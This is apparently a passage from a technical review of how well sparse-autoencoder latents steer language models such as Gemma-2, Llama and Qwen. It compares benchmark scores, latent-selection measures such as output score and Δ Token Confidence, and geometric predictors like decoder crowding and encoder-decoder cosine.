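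The concepts in *AxBench* are labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents with labels written by a language model. The researchers drew 500 labels at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they took the latent with that label, used its encoder to detect the concept in passages, and added its decoder vector to steer.

The steered model answered ten everyday instructions at 14 coefficients. The researchers chose the best coefficient for each concept on five instructions and reported the score on the other five. A language model judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

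The table gives averages over the four layers. Detection is the AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, labelled latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
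| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The labelled latents detected their own concepts poorly, which suggests that many labels did not accurately describe even when the latents fire. The researchers therefore also tried the latent that best separated labelled training passages for each concept. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve, so choosing a latent by its encoder's performance did not produce a better decoder vector.

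The linear probe and difference-in-means provide similar evidence without an SAE. They detect concepts almost equally well, but difference-in-means steers more than twice as well as the probe. This is expected from the earlier example with two overlapping vectors, since a difference of averages can stay closer to the vector the model writes than a classifier's weights do.

One vector can still work reasonably well for both detection and steering. ReFT-r1, which is trained for both, detects nearly as well as the best method and steers better than every other method in the table except prompting.

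Making a latent fire more strongly does not always raise the concept rating. In the earlier layers, the rating rose and then fell as the coefficient grew, even though a JumpReLU latent with a positive alignment score keeps firing more strongly.

### Input and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) attribute part of this poor result to the choice of latents. They project each decoder vector onto the model's vocabulary, as Liu and Deng did, and compute two scores from the 20 tokens the vector promotes most.

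The input score uses 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly. It takes the token in each sentence where the latent fires most and measures the fraction of these tokens that appear in the list. A high score means that the latent fires on the same words that its decoder vector promotes.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without steering. The steered run raises the latent by ten times the highest firing strength of any latent on the prompt. They then take the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

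P = (1 − r/V) p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers P's first factor only to 0.996. The score is therefore almost exactly the increase in one token's probability. Computing it takes about six seconds per latent.

A latent's input and output scores can differ widely. A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary" and promotes the same word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is practically zero. With strong steering, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81, but its input score is 0. Steering with it produced text about a girl with "her hair a mess".

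A latent can therefore have a low output score even when its encoder and decoder agree. The "primary" latent detects and writes the same word, and the later layers then predict what comes next. Conversely, a latent that helps the model predict "hair" has to fire before that word appears, so its input score tends to be low.

Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. High input scores occurred mainly in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often produced a word that commonly accompanies their top token, such as "lenses" for a latent that promotes "contact".

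Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens per continuation from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size gave no significant gain. Part of the improvement came from favouring later layers, where the average was already about 0.8 without filtering. The test is also somewhat circular, because it counts tokens from the same list that defines the output score.

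The concepts and ratings from *AxBench* provide a more independent test. The table gives steering scores on Gemma-2-9B.

| Latents or method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, reported by *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, reported by *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |

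Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered latents with the original SAE figures. Relative to their own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the gain appeared before any filtering, and they suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain it. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. Their edit also differed slightly from the original, because it passed on the SAE's reconstruction without adding the error back.

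ReFT-r1 wasn't rerun under these conditions, so its lower score at layer 31 is weak evidence that filtered SAEs steer better. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the filter, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500. Someone who needs a particular concept may find no suitable latent left. The filter is good at identifying decoder vectors that have a recognisable effect on the output. It measures this effect without using the latent's encoder vector, so the gain doesn't depend on a closer match between encoder and decoder.

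### Latents matched to human tags

In a 2026 reply to *AxBench*, Jørgensen and Hansen claimed that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They replaced the machine-written labels with Stack Exchange tags, using the matching method described earlier.

Their match score is an F1 score adjusted as if only one post in a thousand had the tag, so false alarms greatly lower the score. They drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with output scores below 0.001, then keep the 50 best matches. Their SAEs are also sparser than those in the benchmark, with about ten latents firing per token. They steer by clamping latents instead of adding a fixed vector.

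On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several of the 11 forums steered less well than prompting but about as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small additions to the model's weights. LoRA scored 0.60 and 0.58 on this model in *AxBench*, so these latents steered three to four times as well as the SAEs did there. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different layers.

Removing the output score filter and using less sparse SAEs each made only a modest difference. *AxBench* had already chosen a separate strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing one for each latent as an improvement. Some of the gain came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher with tags such as "baseball" than with Neuronpedia labels. Easier concepts don't explain the whole gain, because the gap in concept ratings between steering and prompting also nearly closed.

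The most informative comparison kept the original Neuronpedia labels and changed only the latents. Latents that had matched a tag steered better than random ones, even without the output score filter. So knowing where a latent fires helps predict how well it steers, although choosing the latent that best detected each concept did not improve steering in *AxBench*. The results may differ because *AxBench* needed a latent for every concept on its list, including very narrow ones, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the clearest matches among many latents and tags.

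The same procedure failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with Llama Scope SAEs. Liu and Deng measured much lower cosines between encoder and decoder vectors in Llama Scope than in Gemma Scope, which might partly explain the failure. But the models and the SAEs' training also differ, and one failure isn't enough to tell how much each difference contributed.

The scoring can also hide a vector's effect. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "China" latent and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described Beijing. The answer got the top concept rating but zero for following the instruction, so its overall score was zero. In another case, a "spain" latent made the model write a code comment in Spanish, but the judge rated the concept as absent.

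### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more understandable latents also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. Their interpretability score measures how accurately a language model can predict, from a latent's description, which texts make the latent fire. They steered with 100 latents from each SAE and scored the results as in *AxBench*.

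The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall's τ of 0.30, which means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better. Differences in sparsity may account for part of this relationship. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the average τ was only 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero. Within these groups, τ was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, where about 50 latents fire per token, and slightly negative for the two least sparse groups.

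Interpretability here depends on when a latent fires, while steering uses its decoder vector. If the encoder and decoder only partly agree, we would expect a weak link between interpretability and steering. But the study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the latents with the most predictable firing are the ones that steer poorly. Many latents may also steer poorly because their decoder vectors have little effect on the output.

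Wang and colleagues tried to remove such latents with a measure they call Δ Token Confidence. They amplify one latent and record the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. Latents that cause a large change in either direction rank higher, whatever the tokens are. The table compares selection by this measure with selection by output score.

| Latents | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
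|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These scores imply an average gain of about 30% over the output score, less than the 52.52% that Wang and colleagues report. Their procedure also tries several subsets of latents and keeps the one that steers best for each SAE, which may inflate the gain. Even so, selecting latents with a measure that doesn't use the label more than doubled the steering score. Much of the poor performance of unselected latents therefore comes from vectors that barely change the model's predictions at the coefficients tested.

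Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective latents. Their evidence is a τ of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection. This shows that more interpretable SAEs don't gain more from selection, but not whether they still steer better afterwards. Testing that would require comparing interpretability with the scores after selection.

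### Crowding among decoder vectors

All selection methods so far need labelled texts or at least one steered run. Khan and colleagues instead predict how hard a latent is to steer from the SAE's decoder vectors alone. Their main predictor is neighbour density, the average cosine between a latent's decoder vector and its 50 nearest neighbours. They compared it with the smallest steering coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

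Latents in dense areas usually needed smaller coefficients. The table gives rank correlations between density and the coefficient needed, for latents that reached the 10-point mark.

| Model | Layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | −0.13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | −0.22 |
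| Qwen3-8B | 18 | about 0 |

A classifier using these geometric measures and how often latents fire together separated latents that needed a coefficient of at most 3 from the rest, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.82. But a regression explained almost none of the variation in the coefficient. The test used only a few coefficients, and in one setting 87 of the 88 latents that reached the threshold needed 2, 3 or 5. Crowding can therefore help decide which latents to try first, but not what coefficient to use.

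In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was positive (0.28) when it included latents that never reached the mark, so crowded latents were harder to steer. Khan and colleagues attribute this reversal to BatchTopK training and the removal of certain unusual activations from the training data. BatchTopK can't be the whole explanation, since their Llama SAEs also used it and showed the usual negative correlation.

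They explain the main result by "co-recruitment", in which steering with one vector also strengthens its neighbours. But the language model doesn't run the SAE, so neighbouring latents can't contribute by firing. A simpler possibility is that a decoder vector surrounded by refusal-related vectors itself points towards refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were on average 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other latents. Using each vector's own cosine with that direction as a predictor would show whether crowding improves the prediction.

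All the tested latents had already fired more on safety-related prompts than on neutral ones and passed a check that they change the model's output. The results therefore cover only the coefficient needed to produce one behaviour, for latents already likely to affect it. A small coefficient doesn't guarantee a consistent effect. Duan found that in Pythia-70M, more crowded decoder vectors had less consistent effects across contexts (correlation −0.36).

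### Whether the encoder–decoder cosine predicts anything

The cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors would most directly test whether the two match, which output scores, Δ Token Confidence and crowding don't measure. Duan includes this cosine among the predictors in the study of side effects described earlier.

One outcome is stability. For each context, Duan takes the cosine between the change that steering makes to the logits and the average change over all contexts, then averages these cosines. A second outcome is the number of later latents that change per unit of effect on the logits. Both describe how clean an edit is, but not whether the text expresses the latent's label.

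A regression predicted stability from geometric measures, including the encoder–decoder cosine, the lengths of the two vectors and crowding. On held-out latents, its predictions had rank correlations with stability of 0.52 in GPT-2 small, 0.39 in Pythia-70M, 0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B. Duan doesn't report a separate result for the cosine, and it is not among the strongest predictors in any model. The strongest predictors had absolute correlations of 0.35 to 0.47 with stability or the number of later latents changed, so the cosine is at best a modest predictor of either.

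In Gemma, the best single predictor of stability was the length of the encoder vector, with a correlation of 0.35. Gemma's decoder vectors all have the same length, so if all latents had the same alignment score, those with longer encoder vectors would have lower cosines between encoder and decoder. Lower cosines would then go with more consistent steering effects, which is the opposite of what would happen if a mismatch made steering worse. This evidence is weak because alignment scores do vary, and because the geometric measures' correlation with stability in Gemma fell from 0.29 to 0.07 after Duan controlled for the size of the effect and the latent's usual firing strength. Still, it doesn't support the idea that clean steering requires the encoder and decoder vectors to point the same way.

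Duan also used the predictions to choose latents for new texts. In GPT-2 small, the latents predicted to do best had a stability of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for those predicted to do worst, and they changed fewer later latents. In Llama, the latents predicted to do best also changed fewer later latents but were not significantly more stable. With an SAE of 128,000 latents instead of 32,000, the same selection method did not significantly improve either measure.

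The cosine may predict little here because the edit αd_i doesn't depend on w_i. A mismatch between w_i and d_i could still make the latent's label misleading. One way to check is to compare cosines with the concept ratings from *AxBench* among latents with similar output scores. If mismatches make labels misleading, steering with low-cosine latents should change the output as much as steering with the others, but produce the labelled concept less often.
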